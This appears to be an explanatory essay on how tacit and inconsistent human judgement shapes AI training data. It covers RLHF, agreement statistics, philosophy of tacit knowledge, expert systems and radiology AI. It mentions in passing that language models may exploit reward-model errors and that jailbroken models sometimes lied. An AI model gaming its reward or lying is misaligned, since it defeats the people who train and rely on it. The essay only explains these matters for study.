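# Tacit human judgement and inconsistent human judgement in AI training data

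## What are tacit judgement and inconsistent judgement, and how do judgements become training data?

Tacit judgement is the ability to judge a case well without being able to say fully how. Judgement is inconsistent when two people reach different verdicts on the same case, or when one person's verdict changes from one day to the next. Both matter for AI because developers train models for many tasks on recorded human judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether a research plan deserves funding. These records may be the best available way to pass on knowledge that experts cannot state, but it is unclear what a model should learn from records that conflict.

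A disagreement between two AI safety researchers illustrates both tacit and inconsistent judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports scores that ten such researchers gave to research proposals written by a language model. Two of them read the same three proposals, A, B and C, on "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The first ranked them A, C, B with strong confidence, and the second ranked them C, A, B with weak confidence. When they discussed their rankings, the first defended A as the simple, foundational step that should come first. The second thought A lacked novelty and preferred C, citing research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. They agreed to disagree. The first researcher moved to giving A and C the same score, 3 out of 5, but still put A nominally on top, and the second still rated C slightly higher.

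Both had used the same rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Its scale ran from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. A 3 was an idea that would not seem out of place if a trainee from MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, brought it up over lunch. Only someone who has heard many such ideas can apply that description, so the rubric relies on knowledge it does not contain.

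The two researchers gave real reasons for their scores, but a third person could not have worked out either set of scores from those reasons alone. "It lacks novelty", for example, leaves open how much novelty should outweigh how much simplicity. This is the problem of tacit judgement, which people cannot state. The conflict between the rankings is a separate problem, and it would remain even if each researcher had written down a complete formula, since the formulas could differ. Tacit judgement can also occur without conflict, as two wine tasters might agree on every bottle and be unable to explain why.

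Reviewers of medical grants describe something similar. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed 65 reviewers for French hospital research programmes, which supplied a checklist of criteria. Most of the external reviewers filled in the checklist at the end, to support an opinion they had already formed. The reviewers also weighted the criteria differently. Of the 34 who thought some mattered more than others, 12 put originality first, 10 methodology and 4 feasibility. These are self-reports, which may not match what the reviewers do, but they suggest that giving reviewers written criteria doesn't ensure that they use them to reach a judgement or that they agree with one another.

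### The basic terms

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but cannot fully put into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, rules or formulas that another person could follow. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* and connect it with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Their material comes from mathematics tutoring. In one exchange, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 plus 2, and the pupil answers 99. The right answer, 56, is explicit knowledge, and anyone can check it by doing the sum. It is much harder to write down what a good tutor should say next.

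A label is a recorded human judgement about one case, which developers use to train or test a model. An annotator is a person who supplies labels, whether a crowd worker or an expert.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and bias is error in the same direction across many judgements. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 134,991 reviews of Norwegian grant applications, uses a thermometer to explain the problem with noise. If two readings of the same body temperature, taken moments apart, differ by 0.3 °C, the thermometer is still usable, but if they differ by 3 °C, it is not. A thermometer that always reads exactly one degree too high has no noise but is biased. Averaging four independent readings halves the typical noise of a single reading, but averaging more readings does not reduce bias.

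Hesselberg and colleagues divide noise into three kinds, following Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because a particular judge is harsh on a particular sort of case, and occasion noise because the same judge would score the same case differently on another day. Inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different people give the same judgement on the same case, reflects all three. Test-retest consistency, the extent to which one person repeats a judgement later, isolates occasion noise.

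By definition, disagreement is noise only if it is unwanted. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences over debatable proposals, and the argument about proposals A and C may well have been of that kind.

### Three routes from judgement to training data

Developers can draw on an expert's judgement by recording the expert's work, recording the expert's verdicts on other work, or using such verdicts to steer a model's output.

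The first route is imitation, in which an expert does the job without explaining it and the model learns to reproduce the result. For language models, engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. They show the model a request and a human-written answer, then adjust the model's internal parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each successive piece of that answer. The tutoring data that Cho and colleagues use has the right form for this, because expert teachers wrote the reply they would have given to each pupil's mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe two drawbacks in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Good answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is often no single correct answer to imitate.

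On the second route, the expert judges each case and the model learns to predict the expert's label. The label might be a category, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice of the better of two outputs (a preference comparison). This trains the model to judge work rather than do it. Baig and colleagues built a test of this skill from 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. They suggest that a model that did this well could stand in for researchers' feedback in real work.

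Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two and adds a further step. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as annotators. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 requests, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered requests from a set of about 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

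The final stage usually includes a brake. In the version that Liu and colleagues set out, training seeks to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those it had after imitation. The number τ sets how much that movement costs. Without such a penalty, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model and are no better by human standards.

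RLHF suits tacit judgement because annotators can give a verdict without explaining it. Liu and colleagues also note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert explains, in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that preferences serve as a proxy for what people want from a model's output because nobody can write down a precise formula for it.

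### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison yields only a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

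The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A has a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. Then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 3 higher, it is about 95%. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves the probability the same, and a reward score has meaning only in comparison with another.

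In training, the developer does this calculation in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that would make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is the natural logarithm of 73/27, about 0.99. More disagreement makes the gap smaller. The formula gives the same answer whether 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or all 100 wavered and happened to split that way. The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, such as the first researcher's rough tie between proposals A and C.

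In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF captures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about the outputs, that the task captures that preference, and that combining the labels of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better than the other, but less so for questions of value or for unfamiliar cases on which an annotator may be making up a view on the spot.

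### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same label. It flatters judges who would often have agreed by luck. Take two reviewers who each vote to fund or reject the same 100 applications (the numbers are invented):

| | Reviewer 2 funds | Reviewer 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 funds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
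| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 applications, which sounds respectable. But each of them rejects 80% of what arrives. Two people who rejected 80% at random, without reading a word, would both reject 64% of the applications (0.8 × 0.8) and both fund 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and so would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

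kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If each reviewer had funded half of the applications and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. The same percentage agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, depending on how common each verdict is, so it helps to see the whole table as well as the coefficient. The correction matters most when agreement is close to chance. In TASTE, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time before discussion. Coin tosses would match 50% of the time, so kappa is about 0.06.

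Other agreement coefficients suit other kinds of data. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two judges, provided every case has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels and can treat a small difference between numerical scores as a smaller disagreement than a large one. The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores and measures the share of their variation that comes from differences between the cases. As Hesselberg and colleagues explain, a value of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", means that three quarters of the variation in reviewers' scores comes from differences between the applications and the rest from everything else, including who reviewed them.

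An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of one judge's scores or of several judges' average. Cho and colleagues had six tutors rate the same set of replies to pupils and found a value of 0.81 for the tutors' averaged scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard conversion, gives about 0.42 for a single tutor. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who pays for one label per case. The coefficient also depends on how varied the cases are. If every application is strong, two reviewers who never differ by more than a point can still have a low intraclass correlation, because their small disagreements are large relative to the differences between applications.

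### Where the two problems meet

Two tutors who disagree about 6 times 9 plus 2 can use the rules of arithmetic to find out which of them is wrong, without asking a third tutor. Sometimes a later outcome settles a disagreement, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. But it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, and a proposal that nobody funds is never tested. When there is no explicit rule or outcome, a judgement can only be checked against another judgement, and the second judge may disagree for reasons that are just as hard to state.

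Baig and colleagues, who built TASTE, write that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, but that people disagree often enough to make it unclear what the truth should be. They therefore kept the cases on which people tend to agree. Each label in the test is one researcher's preference, and the human score of 77% estimates how often other researchers' scores point the same way. The score measures agreement, not how often any of them were right about the research.

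The same holds when the judge is a model. *InsightPro* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas with language models, tested whether a model's scores were reliable. Three experts rated 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59. This is a fair argument for using the model in place of one of these experts. But a mistake that all three experts shared, and that the model had picked up, would not show in either number.

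## Why was expert judgement thought impossible to write down?

In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers argued that nobody can turn a skilled person's judgement into a set of written instructions. Some of their arguments were about what experts can report about themselves, and others were about whether any set of rules could do an expert's job. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tested this in practice by interviewing experts and trying to turn their answers into computer programs.

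### Polanyi on attending and relying

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, set out his theory of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He had trained as a doctor, and one of his examples came from a radiology class. As Héder recounts in *Knowing your robot* (2026), the professor could not say exactly what the students should look for in an X-ray of the lungs and used terms that sounded vague. The students still learned to find the right features on images they had not seen before.

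Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. Somebody who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on details of the eyes and mouth, mostly without being able to list them. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues roughly as follows:

1. In using a skill or recognising a thing, a person attends to the whole and relies on many particulars, such as small muscle movements or details of a face.
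2. People often cannot identify the particulars that they know only by relying on them.
3. If they turn their attention to a particular, it stops working as a clue, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and can no longer play.
4. So people cannot fully state the knowledge they are using.

For the second premise he cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked. Lazarus and McCleary could list the shock syllables because they had chosen them. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about what people can report, but leaves open what an observer could find out about them.

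Polanyi agrees that motion studies, in which an observer breaks a skill down into its movements, can identify some of what the performer cannot tell. But he argues that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover the knack of coordinating them. Teaching likewise relies on the pupil to work out something the teacher has not managed to say.

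His best example is a formula. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side must steer into a curve on that side, and Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the radius r of the curve as proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. With gravity included, and for small angles measured in radians, this becomes

r = v² / (9.8 × α)

A cyclist leaning 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) at 5 metres per second needs to follow a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres. Doubling the lean halves the radius. Polanyi is surely right that nobody learns to ride by studying this formula, but his point is about how much a sentence can help a learner. The formula still describes something cyclists rely on without knowing it, and an engineer could build it into a machine with a sensor and a motor. Héder has argued that robots can ride bicycles.

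Polanyi also claims more generally that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Somebody who has memorised a driving manual still has to connect its words with the pedals. On this view, every written instruction, even one that seems perfectly clear, needs a reader who already knows how to interpret it.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar point by a different route. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked a view he called intellectualist, on which an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some rule or truth and then acts on it. He returned to the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). It can take this form:

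1. Suppose that every intelligent action requires a prior act of considering a rule.
2. Considering a rule is something that people can do intelligently or stupidly. They may pick the wrong rule, or not see how it applies.
3. So the act of considering must itself be intelligent, and by the first premise it requires an earlier act of the same kind, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts, yet people do act intelligently.
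5. So the supposition is false, and some intelligent action does not come from considering rules.

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. Adding a maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. The lunchtime standard in the TASTE rubric has the same problem, since a note explaining it would help only people who could apply the note.

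Ryle writes that it is always possible in principle to state the reasons why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he gives cookery books and Aristotle's logic as examples. He thinks such principles are useful to beginners, but he denies that knowing them amounts to having the skill. He also observes that giving good advice takes abilities of its own, to abstract, to express and to impress, so someone who performs badly may still advise well. If so, the best performer in a field may not be the best person to ask for its rules.

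Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They object to the assumption that people must consider knowledge before using it. Someone opening a door normally uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it without separately thinking about it. If people can use knowledge this way, the regress does not begin. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They add that she must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning that she must think of that way of riding as a rider does, not merely as someone watching a film of it would.

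Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She asks what it takes for the rider to think of the truth in the correct way. If the rider can do this well or badly, she argues, then Stanley and Williamson have moved the problem without solving it. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but it may matter less here than it appears to. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how is knowing that, a person can read the true sentence about how to ride and lack the practical way of thinking about it, so a teacher may still be unable to write down everything the rider knows.

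### Wittgenstein and McDowell on rules and cases

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an example that appears to pose a problem for even the clearest rules. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, thinking he is carrying on in the same way. His first 500 numbers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". More examples would rule out that reading, but not similar ones in which the change comes at 2000 or at a million. Explaining the rule in words has the same problem, because the pupil may understand "the same each time" in his own way.

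Wittgenstein argues that any finite run of examples fits more than one rule, and that any explanation of a rule can be read in more than one way. He concludes that neither the examples nor the formula alone determines the right next step. People agree on 1002 because they share training, reactions and a sense of what is similar to what. He did not think this made the answer doubtful.

This is an important result about rules, but it does not show that expert judgement is special. It applies equally to adding 2, which a pocket calculator can do, and to diagnosing lung disease.

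John McDowell put the argument to a narrower use. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, asks what a kind person knows. It can't be simply that one should avoid upsetting people, since it is sometimes right to upset a person in order to respect someone else's rights. A kind person also has to see when that is so. McDowell's case against writing such knowledge down is this:

1. As Aristotle held, the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.
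2. However carefully people draw up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, and not because they have changed their minds.
3. The conviction that some exact formula must nevertheless guide a consistent judge comes from a mistaken picture of rule-following, which Wittgenstein's example undermines.
4. So there is no reason to believe in the formula, and a moral outlook does not admit of codification.

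McDowell replaces the formula with a kind of perception. Suppose somebody on the way to a party hears that a friend is in trouble. Of the many facts about the situation, the friend's trouble stands out to a good person, who stays to talk to the friend. When two people disagree about such a case and have run out of arguments, one of them may only be able to say "You simply aren't seeing it". McDowell insists that the judgement can still be correct. Parents and teachers pass on this kind of judgement by showing what to do in a few instances and explaining some of the reasons, and the learner goes on to judge new cases.

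The third premise removes a reason for thinking that a formula must exist, but it doesn't show that none does. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which McDowell presents as something that should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader. Past codes have had exceptions, but a defender of codes could respond by proposing a longer one.

Inconsistent judges raise another difficulty. On McDowell's account, people discover that a rule has failed when its verdict strikes them as wrong. But if the same person would have accepted that verdict on another day, the mismatch may come from the judge's error rather than a flaw in the rule. And if two people each tell the other "You simply aren't seeing it", a third person has little basis for deciding which of them to believe. McDowell allows that either might persuade the other by describing the case better, but he says such arguments never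 compel agreement as a proof does.

### Dreyfus on background, and Turing's earlier reply

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, applied this family of arguments to computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticized programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that a rule holds only other things being equal, and that people can tell when they are not because they have a background understanding of ordinary situations. They acquire this understanding by having a body and growing up among others. For instance, a rule to drive two seconds behind the next car fails on ice or beside an ambulance. A programmer can add those exceptions, but they have exceptions too, and the program also needs a way to select which of its many facts matter at the moment. Dreyfus concluded that programs of this kind would never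 match skilled people in everyday situations.

With his brother Stuart, an engineer, he also described how people become experts. Novices follow rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at a set speed. With experience they take in more of the situation, and eventually they respond to it directly, changing gear by the feel of the car. If this is right, a programmer who asks experts for their rules will probably hear the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

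Alan Turing had answered a simpler version of the argument, which he called the argument from the informality of behaviour, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950. According to this argument, people cannot be machines because machines run on rules, and no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when traffic lights show red and green together. Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is one that a person can follow knowingly, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour describes what a body does whether or not its owner knows it, such as squeaking when pinched. The lack of complete rules of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws of behaviour, and Turing thought we could never say we had searched long enough to rule them out.

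Turing added that laws can be very hard to find even where they certainly exist. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Its rules were completely explicit, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

Turing's distinction weakens any argument that because experts do not follow rules, no machine could do what they do. It is a weaker objection to Dreyfus's claim about the programs of the 1970s, because programmers had to write down the rules those programs followed.

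### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject by studying the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed members of each. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff.

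Scientists left out some of the missing knowledge on purpose. One said that published articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other gaps were accidental. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

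Collins did not claim that building the laser from articles was impossible, and seven laboratories are too few to show it. The source laboratories themselves did not fully understand why their lasers worked, so the articles could hardly have explained it. He later came to think that the study had run different things together. In a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which usually occur together:

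| Kind | Why it is tacit | Example | Could someone make it explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or do not realise that others need it | The importance of the laser's transformer | Yes, a bit at a time |
| Somatic | It depends on how human bodies and brains work | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, in principle |
| Collective | It belongs to a group, and people get it by living in the group | Knowing how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable | Not "as far as we can foresee" |

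The best-known field study of tacit knowledge is Harry Collins's study of laser builders. By his own account, much of what the builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could have written down.

Collins thinks collective knowledge is the kind that machines cannot have. He says a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much variation in the bread is tolerable, because that depends on what people in a particular society accept. Similarly, everyone involved in a martial arts match knows that hitting the opponent with a baseball bat would not count as winning. Collins argues that such judgements depend on a community's current practices, which people learn only by taking part in its life, and that machines do not take part. He allows that "some genius" may one day explain how it works.

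Language models challenge the second step because they take in much of what communities write. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that they could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he still finds something missing. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of knowing what not to read. Physicists dismiss fringe papers in their own field with little hesitation, and the paper attributes this skill to long face-to-face contact with other experts.

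Collins and colleagues asked several language models to write up an invented discovery by the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's search. This is weak evidence for the kind of barrier Collins describes, because both errors are factual and a physicist can explain each in a sentence, as the paper does. Collins's own career also complicates the case, because he seems to have acquired much of the researchers' collective knowledge without doing the physics. He is not a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed for one in tests where the judges saw only answers to questions. The dispute is over whether text alone could have given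 him the same knowledge.

### Expert systems as a practical test

While philosophers debated the question, engineers built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from written rules. The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed an expert, often asking for a running commentary on real cases, and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". They then ran the program on new cases and showed the expert its mistakes. The expert explained what the rules left out, the engineers added or changed a rule, and they repeated the process.

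MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, had around 500 rules. Under one rule, a certain kind of blood infection, a sample from a normally sterile site and bacteria that had probably entered through the gut together counted as suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, for a particular organism. The strengths were an attempt to record how much a doctor would rely on each clue. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty.

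So people could write down a useful part of expert judgement, at least in one narrow subject, but the work was slow. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck of the field, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the usual name for the problem. Experts were busy, and each rule took up their time. They left out what seemed too obvious to mention, gave textbook rules that they did not follow themselves, or knew that the program was wrong but could not say why. New rules could also interfere with old ones. A system with 500 rules has 124,750 pairs that might interact, and nobody could check them all by hand. The program also had no common sense to fall back on when a case fell outside its subject.

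These complaints fit what Polanyi and Dreyfus had predicted, but we cannot tell from them which kind of tacit knowledge was to blame. If an expert merely forgets to mention something obvious, that knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, and a better interviewer might get it out. Cost may explain the complaints as much as the philosophical arguments do. Rules worked well enough to be worth paying for in some businesses. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used a system with thousands of them to configure customers' orders.

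The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati writes in Communications of the ACM that computers could play chess and run expert systems long before they could recognise a face, roughly the reverse of the order in which children develop. People had explicit knowledge of the earlier tasks and could program it in, but nobody could tell a computer how to recognise a face. Programs learned to recognise faces by finding patterns in labelled examples. Kambhampati complains that engineers now use this approach even where good explicit knowledge is available.

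### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"You can't write it down" may mean that the expert cannot state the knowledge, that nobody can, or that a machine cannot acquire it. Polanyi gives good grounds for the claim about experts, and the interviews from the work on MYCIN's successors and rivals fit this claim. But his grounds don't show that nobody can state the knowledge, since the shock syllables, the bicycle formula and the laser's transformer are all things that one person relied on or lacked and another could put into words. McDowell's argument bears on whether anyone could state the knowledge, but only for judgements that have no exact formula, and he gives no way to tell these from judgements whose formula is merely long.

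The claim about machines also assumes that a machine can use only what somebody has stated. That was true of expert systems but is not true of programs that learn from examples, as driving shows. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Dreyfus said computers would never drive cars, because people cannot state the skill as explicit instructions. Collins said that they would never drive through traffic to a destination, because dealing with other drivers takes social knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through city traffic, so Dreyfus's prediction was wrong, even if he was right that no one can write out a good driver's skill.

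Collins's mistake is harder to explain. Machines may have acquired some collective knowledge, or driving in traffic may need less of it than he supposed. He holds that once a machine can do a task, the knowledge involved has turned out to be explicable. This risks making "collective" mean whatever machines cannot do yet. Collins has tried to guard against this by naming a test in advance, a demanding version of Turing's imitation game that would require common sense.

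Lowney does not think either man was really wrong about the skill. He thinks a machine's success does not make the knowledge explicit, because the inner layers of a neural network are too tangled for anyone to read rules from them. Whether the knowledge has been written down depends largely on what counts as writing it down. An engineer can print every number in a network, and a person could then do the calculation by hand, but this would not teach them how to drive. For a network with a billion numbers, a single output would take about 32 years at one multiplication a second.

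## Does learning from examples avoid the need to put judgement into words?

A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rule behind them. The expert only has to judge cases, and the program can apply the pattern in those judgements to new cases if it holds there too. Whether this works depends on what the examples contain.

### The case for learning from examples

The difficulty of putting tacit knowledge into words got its usual name from the economist David Autor's "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth" (2014). Autor argued that computers had taken over tasks such as bookkeeping because programmers could write down every step, but had made far less progress with tasks that people do by tacit knowledge, such as recognising a chair. A rule that requires four legs and a back excludes stools, while a rule loose enough to include stools will probably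 include tables as well. Machine learning avoids the need for such a rule by finding which features go with the tag "chair" in a large number of pictures that people have tagged. Autor was cautious about how far this would go. He found the results at the time uneven, and reported that some researchers suspected such programs would be right on average but keep missing the most informative exceptions.

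Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) provide some evidence from an ordinary workplace. In *Generative AI at Work*, they followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant built on a language model. The assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations, with records of whether the agent solved the problem and whether that agent was a top performer. It suggested replies to agents during customer chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reported an average gain of 14%, with a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled workers and very little for experienced ones.

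This fits the idea that the assistant passed on what the best agents did, since those agents would have little to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence for this idea suggestive. But the assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, which may have helped novices because they did not yet know where to look. Some of the knowledge it spread was probably explicit already.

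Some engineers went further and treated examples as all that a machine should need. In his 2019 Turing Award lecture, Geoffrey Hinton jokingly called giving computers task-specific knowledge "intelligent design" and said he preferred learning. Subbarao Kambhampati answers him in a Communications of the ACM essay about what he calls "Polanyi's revenge", objecting to the use of examples for tasks that people designed and whose rules they can state. One team had a program learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. Kambhampati also mentions anecdotal reports of companies turning their standard operating procedures into training data so that a model could relearn the procedures. This is as inefficient as a new employee refusing to be told the procedures and insisting on learning them by watching.

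Kambhampati is worried about safety as well as waste. If a doctor and a diagnostic program share nothing except raw data, the doctor has no good way to question or correct the program's verdicts. He was writing about systems that took in little besides labelled data. People can now give a language model a written procedure along with the case, which weakens this part of his complaint. But a written procedure leaves out whatever its author could not state, and developers still depend on examples for that.

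### A verdict without the practice behind it

Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, compares labelling to grinding beef until it fits through a small tube and expecting a steak at the other end. An expert may compare images, ask questions and have second thoughts about a case, but the training data will contain only one word, such as "malignant".

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe doctors facing this problem at a large American hospital they call Urbanside. From January to November 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department, most of whom also worked as radiologists, while the department considered five AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and analysed more than 150 articles about such tools.

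The managers had picked the tools largely for their published accuracy, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the brain-tumour tool, developers used a similar score for how well two outlines overlap.

| Tool | Source of the training labels | Published score | After the hospital's trial |
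|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists' assessments | 0.989 | Moved forward |
| Outline of a brain tumour | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | Moved forward |
| Finding urgent chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Moved forward |
| Cancer on a mammogram | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93 | Unclear |
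| Cancer on a breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | 0.88 | Unclear |

The hospital then tried each tool on its own cases, mostly using the opinions of one or two of its radiologists as the right answers. All five tools disappointed, and one manager said that a tumour outline included half the scalp.

To find out why, the managers compared the information the tools used with their own practice. Radiologists reading a mammogram look at the patient's earlier images, and Lebovitz and colleagues report that the profession considers it malpractice not to. The mammography tool used a single current image. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images, without clinical information that the managers thought very important. The tools' data also didn't include the further steps radiologists could take until they were sure enough to act, such as ordering another kind of scan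 or discussing the case with a colleague.

The best reply to this objection is that much of the missing information was ordinary. Earlier mammograms are files in a hospital archive, and developers could add them without asking radiologists to explain how they use them. If developers leave such information out, more examples won't make up for it. Suppose a radiologist calls a certain kind of spot suspicious if it has grown since last year, and 30% of such spots have grown (the numbers are invented). A model that gets only this year's image can't tell which spots have grown. If it is trained to make as few errors as possible, it will call them all harmless and be wrong about 30% of them, however many examples it trains on. With last year's image as well, it could learn the pattern without anyone mentioning growth.

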